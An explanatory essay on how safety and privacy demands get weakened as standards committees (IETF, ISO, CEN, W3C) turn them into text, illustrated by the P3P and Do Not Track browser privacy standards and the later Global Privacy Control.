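# How safety concepts change when they are written into industry interoperability standards

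## What interoperability standards are and how a committee settles their text

A technical standard is a published specification that many organisations follow so that their products or records fit together. Standards fix the pitch of a screw thread, the format of a web page and the steps of a laboratory test. The standards bodies that write them include the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the core protocols of the internet; the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which works on the web; ISO and IEC, two large international bodies made up of national standards bodies; and CEN and CENELEC, their European counterparts. Committees within these bodies write the standards, and their members are largely engineers whose employers sell the products the standards cover.

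Ideas about safety, security and privacy often reach products through standards. A researcher, a legislator or a campaign group states what a product ought to do for people, and a committee turns the demand into text that an engineer can build from and an auditor can check. In the United States, lawmakers often point to an existing private standard and make it binding, as O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung describe in an essay on AI safety standards. The European Union tends to pass a law in general terms first, and the European Commission then asks the European standards bodies for a *harmonised standard* that gives the law technical form. Once the EU's Official Journal cites the standard, products that follow it gain a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities presume that they meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A committee's wording can therefore settle what the law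 means in practice. When the European Union (2012) adopted its regulation on standardisation, the legislators noted that such requirements need precise definition "to avoid misinterpretation on the part of" the standards bodies.

### Protocols, shared tests and management standards

The simplest kind of interoperability standard is a protocol, a set of rules for what one machine sends and how another answers. If two companies interpret a protocol differently, their products fail to connect and people notice the disagreement. Another kind of standard defines a shared test, so that a buyer can compare results from two laboratories that measured the same property by the same method.

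Management and conformity standards deal with organisations more than with machines. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) give examples from AI in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation runs its AI-related processes as a whole, while ISO 31000 and its AI companion, ISO/IEC 23894, cover how an organisation identifies, analyses, evaluates and treats risks. These standards do not connect devices, and O’Keefe and colleagues treat safety standards and interoperability standards as separate groups. Management standards still support a kind of interoperability, because they make compliance evidence interchangeable between firms. A hospital in Lyon can accept a certificate that an auditor in Osaka gave to a supplier, without sending its own inspectors, because both sides know which clauses the auditor checked.

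A certificate remains useful in trade as long as buyers accept it, even if the clause behind it requires very little. Protocols can have the same problem with safety, because two programs may connect perfectly without protecting anyone.

In all three families, a company must follow only the *normative* text to claim conformity. *Informative* text, such as notes and examples, explains or advises. A committee can therefore change whether a sentence is binding by moving it from one to the other, without rewording it.

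### Rough consensus at the IETF

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has participants but no members, so officially it does not vote. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010) describes how a proposal moves to publication. Participants who see a problem form a working group, which needs the approval of a steering group of about twenty people. Anyone may then post a proposal, called an Internet-Draft. The working group debates it on a mailing list and at three meetings a year while its authors revise it. A draft expires if nobody revises it for six months. When the chair judges that the working group has reached "rough consensus", the group holds a last call for comments among its participants. The steering group then reviews the text and puts it to the whole IETF. If no serious problem remains, the IETF publishes it as a Request for Comments (RFC). Drafts that working groups received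 between 1993 and 2003 and that became standards took an average of 774 days.

Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, says the chair should ask whether anyone cannot live with option A, and why, rather than whether everyone likes it, because someone always prefers option B. The group must then understand each objection and answer it on technical grounds, but it doesn't have to accommodate the objection.

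On this view, a hundred people in favour and five against may fall short of consensus. In Resnick's example, a few engineers warn that a protocol will congest the network and has no way of backing off. A hundred others declare the document ready, but nobody answers the objection, so the issue remains open and the chair cannot go ahead. If an objector instead recruits a hundred colleagues, some of them from sales and marketing, to repeat a point the group has already answered, the chair may overrule them all. IETF participants hum for or against a proposal so that the chair can gauge opinion in the room without counting votes.

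Resnick also does not count it as agreement when an objector gives up from exhaustion, or when two camps each drop a real objection in return for the other's silence, which Resnick calls "horse-trading". The document is advisory, though, and Resnick admits that many current IETF practices do not match these principles and that groups quite often let the majority win. Much depends on the chair's technical judgement and on the right of appeal.

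*Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) gives fixed meanings to the words in which a group records its agreement. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD marks a recommendation that an implementer may set aside for a valid reason, after weighing the consequences. MAY marks an optional item, which one vendor can include and another leave out, but their products must still work together. Bradner asked specification writers to use such imperatives sparingly, and only where interoperation needs them or where they limit behaviour that could cause harm, which leaves room for safety requirements. But in the same passage he warned against imposing a method on implementers when interoperation does not require it, and an engineer who dislikes a safety MUST can cite that warning.

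### National enquiry and vote at ISO and CEN

National standards bodies vote on standards at ISO and CEN. Under the first common rulebook from ISO and IEC (ISO/IEC, 2026), an international standard goes through preliminary, proposal, preparation, committee, enquiry, approval and publication stages. A course for committee members by Standards Norway (2024), the Norwegian national body, describes the committee and enquiry stages. The committee can circulate successive drafts among its members until they agree on the technical content. ISO's central office then sends a Draft International Standard to all ISO members, who have twelve weeks to vote and comment. The draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members favour it and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative.

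Under CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026), work on the text of a European standard begins in a working group of experts. National bodies appoint these experts, who serve in a personal capacity but should know their national positions to reduce the risk that the text is later rejected. The working group drafts the text and reports to a technical committee, to which each country may send up to three delegates. Each delegation must convey a national point of view that takes account of all the interests affected. The European Commission and other organisations with a formal liaison may attend but not vote. The chair seeks unanimity, then consensus, and can fall back on a majority if both fail.

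The draft then goes to public enquiry. Small Business Standards' *How are standards drafted* explains that anyone with an interest may comment at this stage, and that the national bodies collect the comments for the technical body to work through. A formal vote on the final version follows. In CEN it needs 55% of the votes cast, from countries with at least 65% of the population of all the countries voting. CENELEC requires a simple majority of votes and 71% of weighted votes. If a standard passes when all members' votes are counted, every national body must adopt it unchanged and withdraw any conflicting standard of its own.

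CEN and CENELEC use a variant of their voting procedure for work that the European Commission has requested. They adopted it to comply with a 2022 EU regulation, according to CEN's *Voting policy*. Officials count the votes of all members, then count those of a core class of members separately. If the two results differ and the members can't reach consensus, the core members' vote decides.

CEN defines consensus much as Resnick does, but with more attention to who is objecting. CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote* defines it as general agreement, without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned, after an effort to reconcile conflicting arguments. It defines unanimity separately, as the absence of any negative vote. CEN also bars technical changes between the formal vote and publication, apart from limited corrections in exceptional cases. The enquiry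 is therefore an outsider's last good chance to change the substance, and by then the working group has usually fixed the structure of the text.

### Why the text moves

Any rule that obliges a committee to deal with objections gives power to the people who object. Simcoe, an economist, modelled this and then measured it; the study appeared in its final form as Simcoe (2012), in *Standard Setting Committees*, and the figures here come from the 2010 manuscript. In the model each committee member sponsors one technology and adoption needs everybody's assent. The member with the best proposal offers it in each round, along with concessions to the rest. A member whose own technology loses will accept only if

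π(x, 0) + γb ≥ βV

Here x is the quality of the proposal, and π(x, 0) is the value of a standard of that quality to a member whose technology loses. The concession is b, and γ, which lies between 0 and 1, is the fraction of its value that the recipient gets. The right-hand side, βV, is the discounted value of holding out for another round. If no member gains privately from winning, or if recipients get the full value of concessions (γ = 1), the committee stops searching at the efficient time. If members do gain privately from winning and recipients get only part of the value of concessions, the committee bargains for too long.

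Simcoe tested this on drafts that IETF working groups received between 1993 and 2003. The sample was the 2,601 drafts, out of 3,521, that went through at least one revision, and the main estimates use only those that became RFCs. Simcoe measured commercial conflict by the share of company and network addresses (.com and .net) on a group's mailing list in the year before a draft arrived, and nicknamed this the "suit-to-beard" ratio. A correlation between that share and delay would prove little on its own, since commercially important work may be harder. So Simcoe used a comparison group of RFCs that the IETF publishes as informational or experimental, without endorsing them. These pass through the same process, often in the same working groups, but nobody gains much by blocking them.

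Delay in the comparison group barely changed with the commercial share. For standards, each extra percentage point added 7.8 days relative to that group. The share rose by about 30 points during the 1990s, adding roughly eight months for a typical standard. The estimate drops to 5.4 days per point when Simcoe compares only documents from the same working group, and rises to 12.3 with a correction for drafts that change track. The direction of the effect looks solid, but its exact size is less certain.

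Simcoe measured only delay, not lost content. Longer bargaining might even produce better standards, as Simcoe points out, unless the committee reaches agreement through a design that tries to satisfy everyone. For safety provisions, that exception seems the likelier danger. A committee has good reason to accommodate an objector who can hold up a text for months, and changing a MUST to a SHOULD is about the easiest concession it can make. This is an extrapolation from the model, and the IETF data cannot confirm it.

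Vendors also supply most of the expert time. Judging by email addresses, people from private organisations made up about half of IETF participants in 1993 and over 80% by 2001, and O'Keefe and colleagues describe industry employees as heavily represented in standards bodies. Resnick wrote the guide to consensus while at Qualcomm, a chipmaker. Email addresses are only a rough proxy for hours of work, but a standard takes years of meetings, and the employers most willing to pay for them are those with products at stake. Authors from universities and non-profits fare worse in the bargaining. Their drafts faced a further delay of three to six months, perhaps because they work on one or two standards and have nothing to trade elsewhere. Resnick's rules protect a minority of one only if somebody raises the issue, so they do little for public-interest concerns when the people affected have no engineer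 on the mailing list.

Systems already in use also affect which design a committee chooses. Resnick describes a dispute in which one participant favours protocol Y and the rest prefer protocol X, which resembles code they have already written. The group agrees that Y is more elegant but chooses X, because an untested design puts interoperability at risk. Resnick presents this as rough consensus working properly, and the engineering reasoning is hard to fault. *Backward compatibility*, the ability of a new version to work with existing systems, is valuable to users. It also means that a new protection has to justify the disruption it causes to equipment that was not designed for it. Network operators made this argument against TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that encrypts web traffic.

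### Four kinds of flattening

*Flattening* happens when a concept is written into a standard and part of what it demanded is lost. An invented example shows the forms flattening can take. After a series of factory accidents, an inquiry concludes that *a person must be able to stop the machine*, and a committee starts writing this into a standard.

| Kind of flattening | What happens to the demand | A clause that does it |
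|---|---|---|
| Narrowing | The standard covers only the part that is easy to specify or measure | "The machine MUST have a red button that cuts motor power within half a second." |
| Turning into procedure | A required result becomes a required process or document | "The manufacturer MUST keep a written stopping procedure and review it every year." |
| Making optional | A duty becomes a recommendation, a hint or an extension | "The machine SHOULD provide a means for a person to stop it." |
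| Shifting responsibility | The duty passes to a party outside the standard, such as the implementer or the user | "Arrangements for stopping the machine are a matter for the site operator." |

A machine can pass the button test even if no worker can reach the button, and the written procedure can describe a method that fails. The third clause lets a maker with a plausible reason leave out the means of stopping altogether. The last clause leaves the maker with no duty, and the site operator may never have read the standard. Still, an honest engineer could defend each clause. For example, a tester can measure half a second, and the site operator does know the layout of the floor. Committees also combine the forms, for instance by recommending a document.

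O'Keefe and colleagues argue that standardisation is a gain rather than a loss. Safety practices start out imprecise and differ from firm to firm, and standardisation restates them in a precise, consistent form that newcomers can adopt and a law can cite. Firms then spend less on working out what to do, so more of them do it. For example, requiring a red stop button of specified dimensions on every machine may prevent more hand injuries than a broader duty that each manufacturer interprets to suit itself.

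Ziosi and colleagues offer some support for this from AI. They compared the safety frameworks of five companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta) with international risk management standards. The company frameworks changed faster and addressed specific dangers, but they differed in terminology and often left implicit what counted as a risk or why a threshold was set where it was. The standards had a mature shared vocabulary for these matters but were abstract and slow to change; ISO reviews its standards every five years. In a comment on O'Keefe and colleagues' essay, a reader who had written an earlier report on AI standards argued that standards raise minimum practice by spreading good practice from the leading firms to the rest, but have difficulty influencing the leaders.

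The usability argument is strongest when a committee narrows a safety concept, because the remaining part is at least precise and many firms will implement it. The argument can also justify requiring a procedure instead of a result, if the procedure tends to produce that result. It does not justify changing a MUST to a SHOULD, because the weaker word is no clearer. Whether it justifies shifting responsibility to another party depends on whether that party knows about the duty and can perform it.

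### What it takes to show capture

None of this amounts to wrongdoing. *Capture* is the stronger charge that a group, by its own action, steered a standard away from its stated public purpose and towards the group's interest. This definition adapts one that Carpenter and Moss (2014) proposed for government regulators in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, where they complained that scholars and journalists diagnosed capture far too readily. They ask an accuser to give an account of the public interest that critics could in principle refute, show that policy shifted away from it and towards the special interest, and provide evidence that the group intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

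Carpenter and Moss's test for capture applies fairly well to standards. To define the public interest, one can use the purpose on record, such as a working group's charter or the Commission's request. One of the two makes a similar suggestion in a ProMarket essay, which is to use the purpose written into statutes. Successive drafts can show a shift, but evidence of its cause has to come from proposals, messages, minutes or testimony. The captor need not be an industry. Carpenter and Moss mention labour unions and activists, and a government agency could qualify on the same terms.

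A head count of committee members does not meet this test, however lopsided it is. It shows that a group had the opportunity to steer the text, but not whether the text changed or who changed it. Carpenter and Moss compare this sort of evidence to a quarrel between a father and son a few days before the father's murder, which is a good reason to question the son but not enough to convict him. Adding that the outcome pleased the majority does not help much, because an industry's wishes and the public interest may coincide, as Carpenter (2014) points out in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, a chapter of the same book. The membership figures for Europe's AI standards committees can therefore justify an inquiry into capture, but more evidence is needed to settle it.

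Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when the public is still better off with the captured rule than with no rule, and strong when the public would be better off scrapping or entirely replacing the rule. A flattened safety standard could easily be weakly captured.

Reiss (2014) would rather not use the word "capture" for close ties between industry and regulator, because it condemns the relationship in advance and hides what industry's knowledge contributes. This is a fair complaint about loose usage, but a test that requires proof of a harmful shift partly answers it. Philip Wallach, in The New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture*, objects that Carpenter and Moss's definition is exceptionally demanding, and that they can hardly name a case that meets it without controversy. Carpenter and Moss accept that their strict definition may lead them to miss some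 real capture.

Capture of a standards committee is easier to miss at some bodies than at others. The IETF keeps public archives of its drafts and mailing lists, which made Simcoe's study of it possible. The CEN-CENELEC rules advise against releasing working documents outside the bodies that cooperate in the work. An outsider who suspects capture there has to prove that the text shifted between drafts that few outsiders may read, so failing to prove it is weaker evidence against capture than it would be at the IETF.

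## Privacy preferences in web browsers: P3P and Do Not Track

Most web pages carry material from several companies. A newspaper's page may load its articles from the newspaper's own servers, and its advertisements and "like" buttons from other companies' servers. Each of these companies can set a *cookie*, a small piece of data that the browser stores and sends back with later requests. The company whose site the reader chose to visit is the *first party*, and the others are *third parties*. An advertising company with content on thousands of sites can receive the same cookie from a reader's browser on all of them, and so build a record of what that person reads.

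The W3C tried twice to give people some control over how websites used their data. Under its Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), websites described their data practices in a form that a browser could compare with the user's preferences. Under Do Not Track, the browser sent each site its user's preference. P3P became a finished standard and Do Not Track never did, but both failed for much the same reason, which was that a site lost little by giving a false answer or none at all.

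### From a privacy policy to a row of tokens

W3C issued P3P 1.0 in April 2002 as a Recommendation, its name for a finished standard (W3C, 2002). Privacy advocates, data protection commissioners and e-commerce companies helped design it. They wanted people to know what a site would do with their data without reading its privacy policy. *The Platform for Privacy Preferences 1.1 (P3P1.1) Specification* (Cranor, Dobbs and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of Claudia, an imaginary shopper who has set her browser to warn her whenever a site asks for her telephone number. The browser fetches the policy for each page she opens and compares it with her settings. She browses a shop's catalogue without interruption and gets a warning only at the checkout.

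To use P3P, a site's owner has to rewrite the privacy policy in XML, a text format with labelled elements that software can read. For each set of data, the owner states what kind of data it is, why the site collects it, who receives it and how long the site keeps it. The owner chooses these answers from fixed lists of 17 categories of data, 12 purposes, 6 kinds of recipient and 5 retention periods, and can also mark most purposes as opt-in or opt-out. The browser finds the policy through a file at a standard address on the site.

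Fetching and reading these files takes time, so the designers added a shortcut for cookies. A site could send a *compact policy*, a string of mostly three-letter tokens, in the same response as the cookie. Compact policies were optional, and the full policy remained authoritative. Cranor and colleagues warn that converting a full policy into a compact one can lose information, and they require sites that use compact policies to make them "in good faith".

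By then, the working group had already cut significant sections from earlier drafts of P3P so that companies could implement a first version quickly. It had also decided that P3P would provide no technical means of making sites keep to their policies. Cranor and colleagues leave enforcement to laws and self-regulatory programmes. Of the four kinds of flattening, this is a shift of responsibility, because P3P openly left parties outside the standard to ensure that policies were true.

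### How Internet Explorer 6 judged a cookie

The tokens mattered because Microsoft decided that Internet Explorer 6 would filter cookies according to their compact policies (Microsoft, 2001). On the default "medium" setting, the browser would reject any third-party cookie that had no compact policy or an "unsatisfactory" one. A policy was "unsatisfactory", broadly, if the site used identifiable data for further purposes without giving the user a choice.

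Microsoft's guide for developers, *Privacy in Internet Explorer*, uses an invented company, Blue Yonder Airlines, to show how the filter worked. The company collects customers' gender, country and postcode for analysis that does not identify anyone, and shares this data with other companies. It also collects email addresses from customers who have agreed to be contacted, but does not share those. Its compact policy covering both sets of data is `CAO PSA CONi OTR OUR DEM ONL`.

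| Token | What the airline declares | How Internet Explorer 6 treats it |
|---|---|---|
| CAO | Customers can see their contact details and some other data | Ignores it |
| PSA | It analyses data under an ID code, without a name | Ignores it |
| CONi | It contacts customers for marketing, if they opt in | On the list of suspect uses, but the "i" excuses it |
| OTR | It shares data with companies that may follow different practices | On the list of suspect uses, with no excuse |
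| OUR | It and its agents use the data | Ignores it |
| DEM | It collects demographic data, such as gender | Ignores it |
| ONL | It collects email addresses or other online contact details | On the list of sensitive data |

A cookie was unsatisfactory if its policy combined a token for sensitive data with a token for a suspect use. The sensitive data were physical contact details, online contact details, government identifiers and financial information. Nine purposes and recipients counted as suspect uses, unless the token was marked "i" for opt-in or "o" for opt-out. Blue Yonder's policy contains both ONL, for online contact details, and OTR, one of the suspect uses, so Internet Explorer would block the cookie when the airline was a third party on another site's page.

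But the airline does not share email addresses. The compact policy combined two sets of data that the full policy kept separate. Microsoft knew about this problem and advised developers to write a separate policy for each kind of cookie. The example then becomes `CAO PSA OTR DEM` and `CAO CONi ONL OUR`, and both pass. All three strings lack a token for how long the airline keeps the data. P3P required one, but Internet Explorer did not check for it.

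The filter's larger gap was that its list of sensitive data left out unique identifiers (UNI) and records of the pages a person visits (NAV). An advertising network could truthfully declare that it gave each browser an identifier, recorded the pages it visited and passed the record to unrelated companies, and the filter would still have treated its cookies as satisfactory. P3P's vocabulary could describe this kind of tracking, but Microsoft narrowed the concept of privacy when it chose which tokens its browser would act on.

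Even so, the default setting got the attention of web companies. eWeek's *IE* reported in October 2001 that the setting was stopping some site features from working properly. BetaNews' *IE6 Privacy Features Cause Advertising Headache* cited internal AOL documents about banner advertisements that failed to display because they had no P3P policy. Some developers did not aim to support stricter settings, and one explained in *RE: IE6 Third Party Compact Policy* (2001) that the site had to work only at the default setting and below.

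### What websites wrote in their policies

A research group at Carnegie Mellon University that included Lorrie Cranor, an author of P3P, later examined what sites had done to meet that target. For *Token Attempt* (Leon, Cranor and colleagues, 2010), the group gathered addresses from the cache of a privacy search engine, a list of sites with a privacy seal from the certification company TRUSTe, the 100 most-visited websites and a list of 75 advertising networks. Their software visited 55,636 addresses in August 2010 and collected compact policies from 33,139 sites.

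The study checked for errors that a program could find without knowing what a site did. Some policies contained tokens that do not exist in P3P, while others left out a required element or contradicted themselves, for instance by declaring telephone marketing but not the collection of telephone numbers. About 34% of the sites (11,176) had at least one such error. Only 21% had the full policy that P3P required alongside a compact one. The error rate falls to about 24% if each domain counts once for each distinct faulty policy, because a few hosting companies repeated the same mistake across many sites. Six domains accounted for almost 40% of the faulty policies.

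Some of the errors in P3P policies were simple mistakes. Site administrators wrote OPT for OTP, or used a token that had existed only in early drafts of P3P. Other errors look deliberate. Amazon's entire policy was the token AMZN, and Facebook's had been HONK in 2009. Neither token has any meaning in P3P.

The evidence of copying is clearer. The invalid string `CAO PSA OUR` appeared 2,756 times, and Leon and colleagues traced it to Microsoft's support website, where Microsoft had recommended it to developers whose pages lost cookies when they displayed content inside a frame. A longer string appeared 4,360 times and came from a blog post that said it would let a cookie "survive any privacy setting". It contained no detectable errors, so the researchers manually checked 30 of the sites that used it. They found no privacy policy on half of them, and none of the policies they did find properly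 matched the tokens.

Internet Explorer's default setting would have classed 99% of all policies as satisfactory, including about 98% of the faulty ones. Leon and colleagues concluded that most errors came from administrators who wrote policies to get past the filter without considering their accuracy. The copied strings are good evidence for this. The 34% figure is less reliable as an estimate for the whole web, because the sample was not random and much of it came from a cache dating back to 2005. It is also a minimum for the sampled sites, because automatic tests cannot detect a false policy with correct syntax.

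TRUSTe's seal did not help much, since 134 of the 391 sealed sites with compact policies had errors in those policies. The advertising networks did better, with errors in one policy out of eleven. However, the researchers had tested the cookies that record a person's opt-out, which are probably the least contentious cookies these companies set.

Microsoft's *Strict P3P Validation* (2013) describes how some large sites, such as YouTube and Facebook, eventually made no attempt to comply with P3P. They sent a compact policy made up of undefined tokens, beginning with the words "This is not a P3P policy!" Internet Explorer accepted their cookies, although it blocked third-party cookies from sites that sent no policy at all. P3P required browsers to treat unknown tokens as if they were absent, a common rule in protocols because it lets later versions add terms without breaking older software.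 But P3P policies state only what a site does, so a missing token means that the site does not do that thing. Browsers therefore had to treat a policy made up of undefined tokens as a promise to collect and use no data.

When Microsoft complained about this in 2012, Google's head of communications, Rachel Whetstone, replied that it was well known to be impractical to comply with Microsoft's request and still offer modern web features (*Google Responds To Microsoft Accusations About Bypassing IE Privacy Setting*). This is a reasonable argument against P3P's ageing vocabulary, but it doesn't justify a header that browsers would treat as a promise, even if anyone who opened it could see the disclaimer.

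Microsoft responded by adding an option to Internet Explorer 10 and 11 to reject policies that contained undefined tokens. The option protected few users because they had to find it and switch it on, and Leon and colleagues had already noted that the vast majority of people leave privacy settings alone. The P3P working group had given up on version 1.1 in 2006 for lack of support from implementers. By 2013 Internet Explorer was the only mainstream browser that supported P3P, and the W3C retired the specification in 2018.

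Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, foresaw false policies in 1999. He wrote that a company that broke its privacy promise would be committing fraud, which was a matter for the law rather than for software or the W3C. In 2002, regulators from several countries agreed that a P3P policy was a statement consumers could rely on. Leon and colleagues thought that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had the power to act against false policies, but it had not done so by 2010. The same weakness affects any label written by the party it describes, including the risk labels on AI agents' tools in the Model Context Protocol.

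### Do Not Track

In 2007 a group of American consumer organisations asked the FTC for a Do Not Track list, modelled on the national register of people who refuse telemarketing calls. They wanted companies to stop tracking anyone who opted out. The version that reached the W3C was much simpler. Jonathan Mayer and Arvind Narayanan of Stanford University and Sid Stamm of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, proposed that the browser send a short line, `DNT: 1`, with every request.

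In the final version of the specification, W3C's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (2019), 1 means that the user prefers not to be tracked and 0 means that the user allows tracking. The browser sends nothing if the user has made no choice. Because the signal contains so little information, it avoids P3P's compression problem, and the difficulty lies entirely in what the recipient must do in response.

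The W3C's Tracking Protection Working Group first met in September 2011. Eckersley and Lowenthal (2011), from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights group) and Mozilla, described the group as a mix of advertisers, browser makers, publishers and public interest groups. The group's home page, W3C's *Tracking Protection Working Group*, gives it the tasks of defining ways to express a preference and ways to block or allow tracking elements. The last charter, W3C's *Tracking Protection Working Group Charter* (2016), mentions only the first. Unlike blocking, a preference has no effect unless trackers cooperate.

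The group split the remaining work between two documents. The first defines the header but expressly sets no requirements for what a site does when it receives the header. It lets a site name the set of rules it claims to follow, and the second document, W3C's *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (2019), offers one such set. A site could support the header correctly and reply that it was disregarding the user's preference.

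### What counts as tracking

When work on the Do Not Track header began, there was no agreement on what it asked sites to stop doing. Dean Hachamovitch, a Microsoft executive, said in an interview about Internet Explorer 9 that the industry was still working out what tracking was. For privacy advocates, tracking meant collecting a person's browsing history across unrelated sites. However, the Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), an association of advertising trade bodies, already ran an opt-out scheme that allowed some collection. People who used it stopped getting advertisements based on their browsing history, but companies could still collect data for purposes such as market research.

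The final definition is closer to the advocates' position. Tracking means collecting data about a particular user's activity across several contexts, and keeping, using or sharing that data outside the context it came from. A context is a set of resources controlled by the same party, or jointly by several parties. Companies with common ownership count as a single party if users can easily discover that they belong together. A large company with a search engine, a video site and an email service under one brand can therefore combine its records from all three without this counting as tracking.

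The duties follow from that definition. A first party that receives `DNT: 1` may still collect data about the visit and use it to personalise its content and advertising, but must not pass the data to third parties that could not have collected it themselves. A third party must not collect data that would connect the user's activity in different contexts, unless the user consents, the data is permanently de-identified, or the collection falls under one of four *permitted uses*:

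- limiting how often a person sees the same advertisement
- billing and auditing, including counts of the unique visitors who saw an advertisement
- security and the detection of fraud
- finding and repairing faults

W3C allowed these uses only if the company collected no more data than it reasonably needed, published how long it kept the data, used the data for nothing else, and avoided unique identifiers when it could reasonably do the job another way. These rules were stricter than the ones advertisers had set for themselves. But advertising companies commonly use an identifier for two of the four uses, counting unique visitors and limiting repeat advertisements. A user who sent `DNT: 1` could still receive an identifying cookie from a third party, and could not see what the company did with it afterwards. The specification let a site link to an outside audit in its reply but did not require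 it.

### The quarrel over the default setting

In mid-2012 Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send `DNT: 1` by default. Advertisers objected at once. At a White House event earlier that year, the DAA had promised to honour browser signals on the understanding that they would reflect a user's choice. Roy Fielding, a founder of the Apache web server project and an editor of the Do Not Track specification, also objected. In September 2012 he changed the standard configuration of Apache, which ran a very large share of the world's websites, to delete the header from all Internet Explorer 10 requests. Other developers protested that this also discarded the signals of people who had chosen to send them, and the project soon withdrew the change.

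The final specification adopts Fielding's principle. A general-purpose browser MUST leave the preference unset until the user makes a choice, though installing a browser called "SuperDoNotTrack" may count as that choice. W3C explains that the signal does not protect privacy by itself, and that recipients will respect it only if they believe the user set it deliberately.

This argument is sound for a voluntary signal, because an advertiser that gives up revenue to respect a preference can fairly ask whether anyone holds it. But the rule also ensured that few people would send the signal, since most never change their settings, and a signal from a few people costs advertisers little. P3P shows that a default can change what sites do when it has consequences. Internet Explorer 6 blocked cookies by default, and thousands of sites responded within months, although most changed only their P3P tokens.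 Microsoft stopped turning on Do Not Track by default in 2015.

### The advertisers' withdrawal and the end of the group

Advertisers argued that data from other sites pays for much of the free web because it makes advertisements more valuable, and that companies also need it to bill clients and detect fraud. They complained that a rule aimed at third parties would hurt small advertising firms but barely affect the largest platforms, since people visit those directly. The definition of a context supports this complaint. But there is also a reason to exempt first parties, which Hachamovitch had given in the Internet Explorer 9 interview: people know they are dealing with the site whose address they can see, but often have no idea who else is on the page.

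Privacy advocates answered that collection itself was the harm. A company that holds someone's reading history can lose it, sell it or hand it to the police, even if the company never uses it to choose an advertisement. The advocates also considered the industry's opt-out inadequate because it relied on cookies, so people who cleared their cookies to protect their privacy also deleted their opt-outs.

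By the summer of 2013 both camps were losing patience. In July the group's chairs rejected a DAA proposal as a basis for the compliance document. Mayer, one of the header's original designers, resigned later that month because he saw no prospect of agreement. The DAA withdrew in September and said it would work on its own browser-based choice mechanism. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, wrote that the withdrawal had made the collapse of the process seem inevitable, and warned that this would damage the case for settling privacy disputes through negotiation between interested parties. The Obama administration had based its privacy policy on that approach.

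Nick Doty, a W3C staff member who became the compliance document's long-term editor, studied the process with Deirdre Mulligan in a 2013 article. They called such documents "techno-policy standards". The term fits Do Not Track well because engineers could settle the header's syntax quickly, but the permitted uses required negotiation over what an industry may do with people's data. Commentators disagreed about whether a standards body should host that negotiation. Digital News Asia's *Web Consortium's failures show limits of self-regulation* called such decision-making undemocratic and argued that bodies like the W3C have no legitimate role in public policy beyond technical standards. The process was still quite open, because the group published its drafts and mailing list, and consumer advocates co-chaired it at times.

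The working group continued without the DAA for more than five years. Both documents became Candidate Recommendations, which the W3C asks companies to try out, but few did. In its last phase, the group tried to show that the header could help sites manage the consent that European privacy law requires. The group closed on 17 January 2019, and the W3C published the two documents as Notes, which carry no endorsement from its members.

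The group's members did not easily agree on why the standard had failed. David Singer of Apple and a colleague drafted a statement saying that too few W3C members had been willing to implement it. Seltzer, of the W3C's staff, thought it more accurate to say that too few sites had been willing to adopt it and that browser makers had stopped developing it. Fielding rewrote the passage for non-specialists, and the published version cites insufficient deployment and no sign of planned support from browsers, third parties or the wider industry. Baycloud, a company whose Mike O'Neill had contributed to the specification, was harsher in *The IABEU's Consent & Transparency Framework fails to meet increasing demand*. It accused browser makers of barely trying to build the consent mechanism and the advertising industry of refusing to respect the signal.

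This record is not strong evidence that advertisers captured the text. The chairs rejected the advertisers' proposal, and the final duties on third parties went well beyond the industry's own scheme. Advertisers had the simpler option of holding out. In Simcoe's model of a committee, a member accepts a proposal that goes against it only if accepting is worth more than holding out, and advertising companies that held out could keep tracking. They could also leave the committee without losing anything. The most serious flattening came from the document's voluntary status, since even its strictest MUST applied only to companies that chose to follow it.

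### A signal with a law behind it

California's first law on Do Not Track changed little because it only required websites, from 2014, to disclose how they responded to the signals, and a site could comply by disclosing that it ignored them. The California Consumer Privacy Act, which took effect in 2020, gave residents the right to stop businesses from selling their personal data. The state's regulations required businesses to accept a browser signal as a valid way to exercise that right.

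A group of browser makers, publishers and privacy organisations launched Global Privacy Control in October 2020. Technically it is almost the same as Do Not Track. The browser sends `Sec-GPC: 1`, and the signal has no value for consent. Unlike with Do Not Track, users now invoke a legal right by sending it. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case in which California's attorney general accused it of ignoring the signal, among other things. Regulators have since brought further cases, and about a dozen American states require businesses to honour such signals. The W3C's Privacy Working Group took on Global Privacy Control as a formal work item in late 2024, and Firefox removed its Do Not Track setting early in 2025.

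Global Privacy Control is less restrictive than Do Not Track would have been. In California, a business that receives the newer signal may not sell personal data or share it for advertising based on a person's activity across different sites. The business may still collect the data for itself and pass it to contractors who work on its behalf. Small businesses are largely exempt. Do Not Track's compliance document would have prevented much third-party collection. A privacy advocate could still reasonably prefer Global Privacy Control, because a business that ignores it risks a penalty and an investigator can test whether a website responds to it.

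Browser makers remained free to leave the signal out, and Chrome, Safari and Edge had no built-in setting for it when California legislators began considering a requirement. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a 2024 bill that would have required one in browsers and mobile operating systems, then signed a narrower bill, Assembly Bill 566, in October 2025. From 1 January 2027, any business that makes a browser must include a setting that sends an opt-out signal and is easy to find and use. Browser makers that comply are not liable if a website ignores the signal, because the website is responsible for honoring it. The law removes the need to install an extension or change browsers, but it does not require the signal to be on by default, and people still have to find the setting and switch it on.

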